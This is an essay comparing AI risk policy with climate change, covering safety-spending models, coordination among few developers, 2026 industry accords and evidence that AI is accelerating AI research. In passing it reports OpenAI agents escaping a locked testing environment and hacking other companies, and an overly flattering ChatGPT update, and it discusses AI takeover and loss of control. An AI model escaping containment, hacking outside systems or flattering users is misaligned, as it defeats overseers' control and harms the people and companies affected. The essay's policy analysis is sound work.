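Charles Jones's work shows how much Bostrom's results depend on the promise of longer lives. In Jones's 2023 model, AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. The planner uses AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption, up from six today. How long this takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If they tire of it slowly (economists call this logarithmic utility), consumption has to rise 55-fold, so the planner runs AI for 40 years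 and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If they tire of it somewhat faster (which also means stronger risk aversion), a rise of 57 per cent is enough, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a total risk of 4 per cent.

A selfish generation should also be willing to pay a great deal for safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule for *s*, the share of national income that people should devote to reducing the risk:

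*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Suppose the effectiveness is 0.01, meaning that spending 1 per cent more lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its current level. Suppose also that the risk is 1 per cent and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

Jones's fuller model gives a much higher figure. He assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years, half of it avoidable, and that spending a whole year's national income on safety would remove half of the avoidable part. On these assumptions, people should spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety every year for the decade. If the risk is half as large, the figure falls to 8.3 per cent. Neither calculation gives any weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave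 up about 4 per cent of its national income to deal with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent.

The 15.8 per cent figure depends on a guess about how effective safety spending would be, which nobody knows. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this and other doubts in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He asked what the money would buy, whether safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, and whether human extinction is no worse than the deaths of all the individuals involved. He also put all AI investment at about 1 per cent of American national income, and spending to limit climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Spending on AI safety can have been only a fraction of that AI investment.

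If Jones is even roughly right, people now alive are neglecting a serious danger to themselves. Free riding among countries and disbelief in the danger are better explanations for this than selfishness towards later generations. Selfishness cannot explain it, because a perfectly selfish generation would spend much more to protect itself.

### Generations that overlap

In *The Structure of Intergenerational Cooperation* (2013), Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that generations can cooperate even if later people cannot repay earlier ones, because cooperation does not require people to repay those who helped them. In a pension scheme, for example, workers support the retired and rely on the next generation of workers to support them in turn.

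Suppose that a generation gives up 2 units to support the old and receives support worth 3 units in its own old age. If it refuses to contribute, it saves 2 units, but it loses 3 if its successors then refuse to support it. Each generation therefore has a selfish reason to contribute, even though the first and the tenth never meet. Gardiner's model rules out this kind of penalty by assuming that generations do not overlap.

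Gardiner argues that the overlap between generations does not remove the basic problem, and he seems right about climate change. Younger people can punish older people only for harm they notice while the older people still need something from them. A generation can pay every pension in full and still cause sea levels to rise after everyone it meets has died.

Heath's argument is stronger for AI, because much of the harm may come sooner. If a loss of control begins to harm people after 30 years, they will still be supporting many of those who allowed it. This gives the older generation some reason to be careful. Young people can also vote against reckless policies or refuse to work for reckless developers. But the threat of later punishment cannot deter anyone from causing extinction, and a locked-in government could ignore it.

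Very long lives would strengthen Heath's case further. Someone who expected to live for 400 years would have a selfish reason to care about the world in 2300, and would live for centuries alongside people not yet born. Gardiner's problem might then largely disappear. Unfortunately, people could live that long only after the present generation had gambled on AI and won.

### Experiments with later groups

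In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues tested how selfishly people treat those who come after them. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing. Players earned nothing by preserving the pool, so each earned the most by taking 20, much as PIP2 assumes.

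Most players took only a sustainable share, but a minority took so much that the pool was almost always exhausted. When the players voted and everyone received the median of the amounts proposed, groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting worked because the moderate majority could restrain the greedy few, and because people willing to hold back no longer feared that others would make their sacrifice pointless. It did not help when it bound only some of the players.

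Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) reported a gloomier result in *Intra- and Intergenerational Discounting in the Climate Game*. They used a version of Milinski's threshold game in which players protected a further reward by contributing enough to a common fund. Some groups would receive the reward the next day and others several weeks later. For the rest, the money would go towards planting trees, whose benefits would arrive over decades and go mostly to other people. Every tree-planting group missed the target. Delaying the reward by several weeks reduced cooperation much less.

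These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Hauser's players only had to refrain from taking too much, whereas Jacquet's had to give up their own money. The tree-planting version also changed both when the reward would come and who would receive it, so it cannot show which change discouraged cooperation.

Hauser's experiment is the closer match for AI, where restraint mostly means not doing something. It suggests that a few reckless developers could do the damage even if most people wanted to protect later generations, and that a national vote to slow down would achieve little if foreign developers could continue. But the experiment leaves out the features that make the choice about AI unlike the choice about carbon, because its players were not risking their own lives and had no chance to live for centuries.

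### Shadow solutions for AI

Gardiner uses the term "shadow solutions" for agreements that serve people alive now but appear to protect future generations. He warns that a generation's hard work on such an agreement is not evidence that it also wants to solve the problem for later generations.

An AI treaty could have the same defect. If governments agreed to delay superintelligence for 9 years, the delay that suits the average person alive today according to the table, leaders could present this as a great sacrifice for future generations and still launch with a 19 per cent risk of extinction. A treaty might also address AI takeovers in the next few years, which frighten voters, but do nothing about a gradual loss of control that would harm their grandchildren.

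Still, a shadow solution for AI might do more good than one for climate, because protecting living people from extinction also protects everyone who might come later. In the example, a purely selfish generation would cut the risk from 50 to 19 per cent, well over half the reduction that concern for humanity's survival would justify. The interests of present and future generations overlap much less when the harm falls only on successors, as in a slow loss of control.

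Gardiner makes a related complaint about geoengineering, the use of large-scale technology to counteract global warming. Some supporters argue that governments are too inert to cut emissions, so researchers should prepare a technical remedy. Gardiner replies that the same inertia would affect how governments used the remedy. The most defensible forms of geoengineering are morally and politically demanding in ways similar to the policies governments have already avoided. He calls this the paradox of political inertia.

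Plans to be careful with AI later face the same difficulty. In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished system, so the best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the pause would come when the rewards were closest, and the developers who had to pause would be the ones who had raced to reach AGI. Bostrom acknowledges that strong competition leaves little room for such a pause, and that today's leader is only a few months ahead.

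Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that no single current approach to controlling superintelligence has better than even odds of working. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while their abilities are growing explosively. If they don't, the developers will have to stop during the most valuable period in their history. Christiano wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.

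### An intergenerational arms race

Gardiner warns that the prospect of increasingly severe climate change might make people less responsible rather than more as the danger gets closer, and set off the equivalent of an arms race between generations. The damage can grow even if each generation has a good excuse, because a generation that harms its successors in self-defence leaves them in a worse position, and they may then have to do the same to the people after them.

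Something similar could happen with AI. Bostrom thinks that if systems just short of AGI change the world's death rate dramatically, they are more likely to raise it than lower it, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. With a higher death rate, people now alive have less reason to wait, because more of them would die before launch. If *m*₀ doubles in the example, from 2.5 to 5 per cent, the best wait for them falls from 9 years to 4, and the risk of extinction at launch rises from 19 to 32 per cent. People who had inherited the dangers of earlier AI would therefore have a sound selfish reason to be less careful with the next kind.

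The steps in a race to build stronger AI might be only a few years apart, so many of the same people would create the danger and then react to it. Unlike Gardiner's separate generations, they could learn from the experience. Building stronger AI in self-defence might also make later people safer if the new systems worked as intended, whereas emitting more carbon dioxide only adds to the warming that later people inherit.

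## Whether a small number of developers makes agreement easier

Gardiner attributes the failure to control climate change partly to the number of parties involved, because billions of people and a great many institutions cause emissions and nobody directs them all. Far fewer parties develop advanced AI. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers met for lunch at the White House and agreed on a joint statement about safety. If climate policy fails because so many parties are involved, the risks of advanced AI should be easier to control.

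### How few they are

In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models in a widely used ranking on 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open-weight.

The leading AI developers come from two countries, the United States and China. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on an index of AI capabilities, the highest of any publicly available model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. An agreement between the two countries could cover both companies.

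The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. *Why AGI is not like climate change* describes computing power as one of the few "legible" inputs to AI development, meaning that outsiders can observe it. Governments that wanted to know who was training a very large model could start by finding out who had the chips.

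Having fewer parties can change their incentives as well as the logistics of reaching agreement. In the earlier example of ten countries, cutting emissions costs a country 3 units and brings each of the ten a benefit of 1, or 10 in total. If only three countries shared those 10 units, each would gain about 3.3 from its own cut, which is more than the 3 it costs, so all three would act without a treaty.

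This reasoning applies better to governments than to companies, because a company's own losses would be a tiny part of the total no matter how few rivals it had. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population. If their governments cared equally about all their citizens, they would take much more of the harm into account than any company does.

Members of a small group can also watch one another. Dasdan cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can look after a shared resource when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor each other, and penalties start low and rise. Frontier developers are a small group, but they cannot see inside each other's laboratories and have no agreed penalties.

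Nuclear weapons offer the most encouraging precedent. As *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out, a handful of rival powers agreed on test bans and a non-proliferation treaty. But the essay also gives reasons to expect less agreement on AI. Training inside a data centre is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground and leaves traces in the air. And a country that lost the race to superintelligence would have no equivalent of a retaliatory strike to deter the winner.

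Dasdan's example of the war in Ukraine is less encouraging. Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. Having only two rivals did not prevent this escalation, though countries at war are a poor guide to how competitors behave in peacetime.

### Fossil fuel producers are few too

Carbon dioxide emissions also look concentrated if one counts the companies that produce fossil fuels instead of the people who burn them. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement released in 2024 to 166 producers. Of these, 32 account for more than half, down from 38 five years earlier. The ten largest account for 27.6 per cent, and Saudi Aramco, the largest, for 4.3 per cent.

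The thirty-two parties are few enough to meet in one room, but they have not agreed to produce less, and almost two thirds of them increased their emissions in 2024.

A large part of the explanation is that governments control 17 of the 20 largest producers. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries proposed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others blocked it. All 17 state-controlled producers belong to countries that opposed the plan, according to the Irish Examiner's *Only 32 fossil fuel firms account for half of world's CO2 emissions*. The governments best placed to limit production therefore profit from it. Concentration helps them block agreement, because each has a great deal to lose and UN climate talks proceed by consensus.

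Investor-owned producers have to lobby for what state-owned ones can get from their owners. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, grades companies from A+ to F on their influence on climate policy. It gave a D or worse to five of the nine large investor-owned producers it assessed and to five of the seven state-owned ones.

The number of producers also understates how many people would have to change. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning what the producers sell. If one company pumps less oil, its customers will still need fuel for their cars and boilers, and they will buy it from another company.

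If oil companies agreed to stop producing oil, the demand for energy would still have to be met in some other way. AI is different because an agreement among frontier developers to halt would stop the dangerous activity itself and leave existing models running.

The problem of ownership carries over more easily. The American government does not own OpenAI or Anthropic, but it values the growth they bring and the advantage they may give it over China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced its agreement with the companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them. The parties still have to want a deal, even though having few of them makes one easier to negotiate.

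### When one careless developer is enough

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global problems by how countries' efforts combine. In an aggregate-effort problem, the result depends on the total effort. Climate change is one, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In a weakest-link problem, such as eradicating smallpox, the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox could spread again from any country where it survived, so it had to be eliminated in every one.

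If a single uncontrollable system could cause a catastrophe, AI looks like a weakest-link problem. Suppose that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of building such a system, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each developer independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 per cent with 5 developers and 64 per cent with 50. By comparison, if one of 50 equal emitters stopped emitting, total emissions would fall by 2 per cent.

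The calculation is a good argument for keeping the number of developers small, but it doesn't yet show that AI is a weakest-link problem. With five equally careful developers, the total risk is almost the sum of the separate risks, so each one's restraint contributes about the same amount. The weakest link matters when one developer is much more careless than the rest:

| Risk from each of four developers | Risk from the fifth | Chance of catastrophe |
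|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 26.2% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 20.3% |

If four of the five developers become twenty times safer, they remove three quarters of the danger when the fifth is as careful as they were at first, but less than a quarter when the fifth is reckless. No fossil fuel producer has that much power over the outcome. If Saudi Aramco carried on and every other source of fossil fuel and cement emissions stopped, those emissions would fall by about 96 per cent.

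A treaty on AI therefore needs nearly complete membership, so having few parties helps more than it does for climate. Suppose that each party is independently 90 per cent likely to join. The chance that all of them join is 59 per cent with five developers, but only 0.5 per cent with 50. An emissions treaty can do without full membership, since 45 of 50 equal emitters would still cover 90 per cent of emissions. But each AI developer can wreck the agreement by staying out, and can therefore demand large concessions for joining.

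Frontier developers' risks are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If a flaw in those methods meant that all 50 developers would fail together or not at all, the total risk would be 2 per cent instead of 64. A frightening accident at one company might also make the others more careful. Competition could raise the risk, because a developer with 49 rivals may take risks that it would avoid with four. If the catastrophe comes from an accumulation of lesser harms, as Kasirzadeh thinks it might, AI is closer to an aggregate-effort problem.

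### How quickly others catch up

The number of developers able to build dangerous systems could grow. The best evidence for this is open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run.

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. The gap between open and closed models will shrink suddenly when somebody releases a better open model. The lags at launch that Raschka lists for earlier models, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, show no steady trend.

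Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. One likely reason for the difference is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material similar to the public questions. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate, especially as the leading companies may have stronger unreleased models.

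Mozilla's figures suggest that the gap between open and closed models could close. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a long time to extrapolate two recent trends, and Raschka's later figures show no sign yet that the gap is closing.

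Even a stable gap would be a problem for an agreement among only the leading developers. If they stopped at today's level and everyone else continued at the present pace, open-weight developers would reach that level in three to ten months. Those developers could then go further, as could anyone able to afford the computing power to build on their models.

The followers might slow down, however, if the leaders did, because some of them learn from the leaders by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Wider entry increases the number of developers who would have to hold back, but it also makes racing less rewarding. As *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes, a developer whose advantage soon spreads to everybody is unlikely to stay ahead.

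The companies do not even agree that there should be only a few of them. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter that presented open weights as the way to make AI safe, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic did not sign it. Both sides have a commercial interest in their view of safety, because a company that sells chips gains from having more developers to sell to, while one that sells access to a closed model gains from having fewer competitors.

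### What the few have agreed so far

The frontier developers often discussed restraint in 2026 but made few binding commitments. On 4 June Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

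A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The text appears in the blogger thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the American government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder points out that they are asking for the means to pause development, without calling for a pause.

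They signed a request that commits no company to anything. OpenAI endorsed the aim in its own statement, but said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta's position is less clear. The Next Web reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Some state lawmakers have urged the companies not to wait for the federal government. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Unlike their laws, the letter is not binding. The companies would probably also want a government's approval first, since a few competitors who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel.

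In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He opposes a general pause. If Congress passed such a law, federal agencies could enforce it against American companies, but it would not bind Moonshot. Moonshot is 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, so a single 90-day wait could use up nearly all of the lead. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

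Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. No other lab has signed up to the limits, and the proposal names nobody who could penalise a lab for exceeding them.

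Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limits based on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. That method could presumably make a model much better at carrying out tasks without much changing its score for predicting text.

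The exchange is a hopeful sign, because two fierce competitors were discussing the terms of a limit in public. It also shows that AI developers have no agreed unit for setting a limit, and a small group cannot enforce a limit it does not know how to measure. Climate negotiators disagree about how much carbon dioxide each country should emit, but they all accept the tonne as the unit.

The companies have signed one document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Zuckerberg was its chief architect, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The one-page accord calls for four layers of safety controls, with no penalties and originally no dates. It is voluntary, though officially described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

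The deadlines came in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

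These steps are useful, and auditors could eventually supply some of the monitoring that Ostrom thought necessary. But the accord does not limit what anyone may build, and the government can enforce it only through informal pressure, such as publicity or its choice of suppliers. AI companies have abandoned voluntary pledges before. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The developers of the best Chinese and the best American open-weight models are therefore both outside the accord, which matters a good deal if safety depends on the weakest link.

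Only governments could close the gap between the two countries, and so far they have not agreed on a treaty. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

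The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a signed text would have had no court or police force to enforce it. Each government could punish the other only as a rival can, for instance by withholding chips or resuming the race.

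## What the speed of AI does to learning and institutions

Even a well-designed treaty takes years to negotiate, and AI may change a lot in that time. The speed of AI affects how soon harm follows the decisions that cause it, how long institutions have to form, and whether people can undo their mistakes. A fast-moving danger can be easier to notice than a slow one but still leave too little time to respond.

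### How fast AI is improving

The best public evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its researchers studied internal data on performance, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026: *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

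*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

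OpenAI has published figures that support this. The Rundown AI reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, and they still complain about the agents' judgement.

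Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold:

1. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
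2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or four to nine times.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. But the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for a third of the research process instead of half, the second step would give 8 to 27 times. Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody knows whether it will, though METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

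The finding surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A legislature planning several years ahead is unlikely to forecast better.

### What climate institutions did with more time

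Climate policy has had far longer to develop than AI policy. Some scientists recognised a potentially serious problem in the 1950s, and the first World Climate Conference met in 1979. The United Nations founded the IPCC in 1988. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992, then agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It now measures countries' plans against the lowest overshoot it considers possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table uses figures from UNEP's text, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

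| Cut in global emissions from the 2025 level | Needed for the lowest overshoot | Expected if countries carry out their new plans in full |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Even full success would therefore deliver at most a third of the cuts needed by 2035, so governments are still not doing enough 38 years after the IPCC began. According to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, countries' plans point to 2.6°C of warming, and every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to the peak.

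There was progress in that time, however. UNEP notes that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than expected. China's role has changed too. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that China refused binding targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen summit. China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, although it still helped block the fossil fuel roadmap at COP30.

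Time seems to have helped climate policy mainly by letting clean energy become cheap, which changed what governments wanted to do. It did much less to make them accept real sacrifices. Gardiner's account predicts this, because extra decades do not make decision-makers bear more of the harm. Thirty more years would not guarantee success with AI either, but a very short period could rule out even the kind of progress that climate policy has made.

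### Remedies and laws that come late

Steve Newman's *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023) applies this history to AI. Newman points out that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023. At the old price, voters would never have accepted laws requiring clean energy.

The price of solar panels fell 400-fold over 48 years, halving about every five and a half years. At that rate, it would fall by less than a third in three years. If an AI takeover could come within three years, as Christiano fears, a safety technique that improved as slowly as solar panels would arrive far too late. Newman also doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, whereas clean energy is now often cheaper than fossil fuels.

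Newman's advice was to "play a long game". Climate campaigners had spent decades building organisations and winning politicians' trust before the United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy. Congress cut back many of its tax credits in 2025. Newman thought the really serious dangers from AI lay in the middle and long run, but METR's findings make that harder to believe. His advice to build organisations before anyone has settled on a policy still makes sense, and may matter more when time is short.

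The EU's AI Act shows how slowly even a willing legislature can move. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers were still debating the text when ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment came into force that postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay matters here mainly as an example of slow regulation, because these duties do little to prevent an AI takeover.

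Acceleration matters because it leaves governments less time to act on a warning. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first unmistakable warning would come six years before the point of no return, after which nothing people could do would avert a catastrophe, if AI kept improving at its old pace. At twice that pace, governments would have three years, about as long as the EU took to pass its law. If progress started at twice the old pace and its speed then doubled every year, they would have just over a year and a half.

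Slow institutions do have one advantage with AI. Newman observes that red tape now mostly harms the climate, because it holds up wind farms and other green projects, whereas obstructing AI development makes people safer but deprives them of its benefits. A regulator that took a year to approve a training run would gain a year for safety research. The delay helps only if the law already forbids developers to proceed without approval and their foreign rivals face similar restrictions.

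### Harm within a term of office

Speed might also make people take AI more seriously than climate change. Gardiner's backloading and deferral both depend on a long delay between emissions and the harm they do, but AI can harm people within months of a decision. American senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, more than three years after the end of the period that Christiano warned about, so a senator who ignores the danger may have to answer for it.

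Cause and effect are also easier to connect with AI than with climate change. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and hacked other companies, OpenAI could trace the attack to its own system, whereas no oil company can trace a particular flood to its own emissions. The leading developers signed the White House accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The accord is weak and the incident may not have caused it, but ten weeks is short compared with the nine years climate negotiators took to get from the founding of the IPCC to the Kyoto Protocol.

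People who build AI often admit the danger, too. Newman contrasts them with the fossil fuel industry, where for decades few acknowledged the climate problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

This difference from climate change is real, but it applies only to harms that people can see, and some of the most important developments take place inside laboratories. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

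Warnings can arrive late even when the technology moves fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months later.

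Openness also carries a risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, publishing the best evidence of a dangerous acceleration could add to the acceleration. Outsiders' tests may not replace the redacted evidence, because the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

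The harm from a slow loss of control would also be backloaded and deferred, however quickly the technology improved. Each new model might arrive within months of the last, but the dependence it created could take decades to do harm.

### Mistakes that people can and cannot undo

Climate change is partly reversible. UNEP thinks people could still bring warming back down to 1.5°C after exceeding it, but every extra fraction of a degree and every extra year above that level raises the risk of permanent changes to ice sheets, coral, ocean circulation and the carbon stored in permafrost. Governments that act late still prevent further damage.

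People can correct many small mistakes with AI much faster and more easily than they can remove carbon dioxide from the air. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, only days after releasing it. But developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it, and a successful AI takeover would leave humans unable to correct anything. Newman adds that AI might gain abilities in a sudden leap and take over before anyone recognised the danger, whereas major changes in the climate unfold more slowly.

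Between these extremes, AI may become hard to remove because people rely on it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect people to build AI so deeply into their private lives, culture and economies that further development becomes harder and harder to resist. A country might still be able to switch its systems off, but no government would accept the consequences.

The most dangerous AI mistakes therefore leave less room for learning than climate change does, although most AI mistakes leave more. This also limits how much societies can rely on coping with harm instead of preventing it. *Notes from the other existential risk* urges people who work on AI safety not to repeat climate campaigners' long-standing mistake of treating adaptation as surrender. That is good advice for job losses or cyberattacks, where better support or stronger defences could limit the damage,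 but adaptation offers little protection once people have permanently lost control of AI.

### Whether small disasters would teach in time

Many people hope that a limited disaster will frighten governments into action before a final one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include this possibility among four "survival stories":

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
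- People ban the research.
- Powerful systems have no goals that would lead them to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

A ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous and to overcome the pressure to race each other. An accident could help with both. It would be the emergency that, as Amodei observed in 2024, the industry had not yet had. It might also give rivals an obvious thing to ban, such as the capability that caused the damage.

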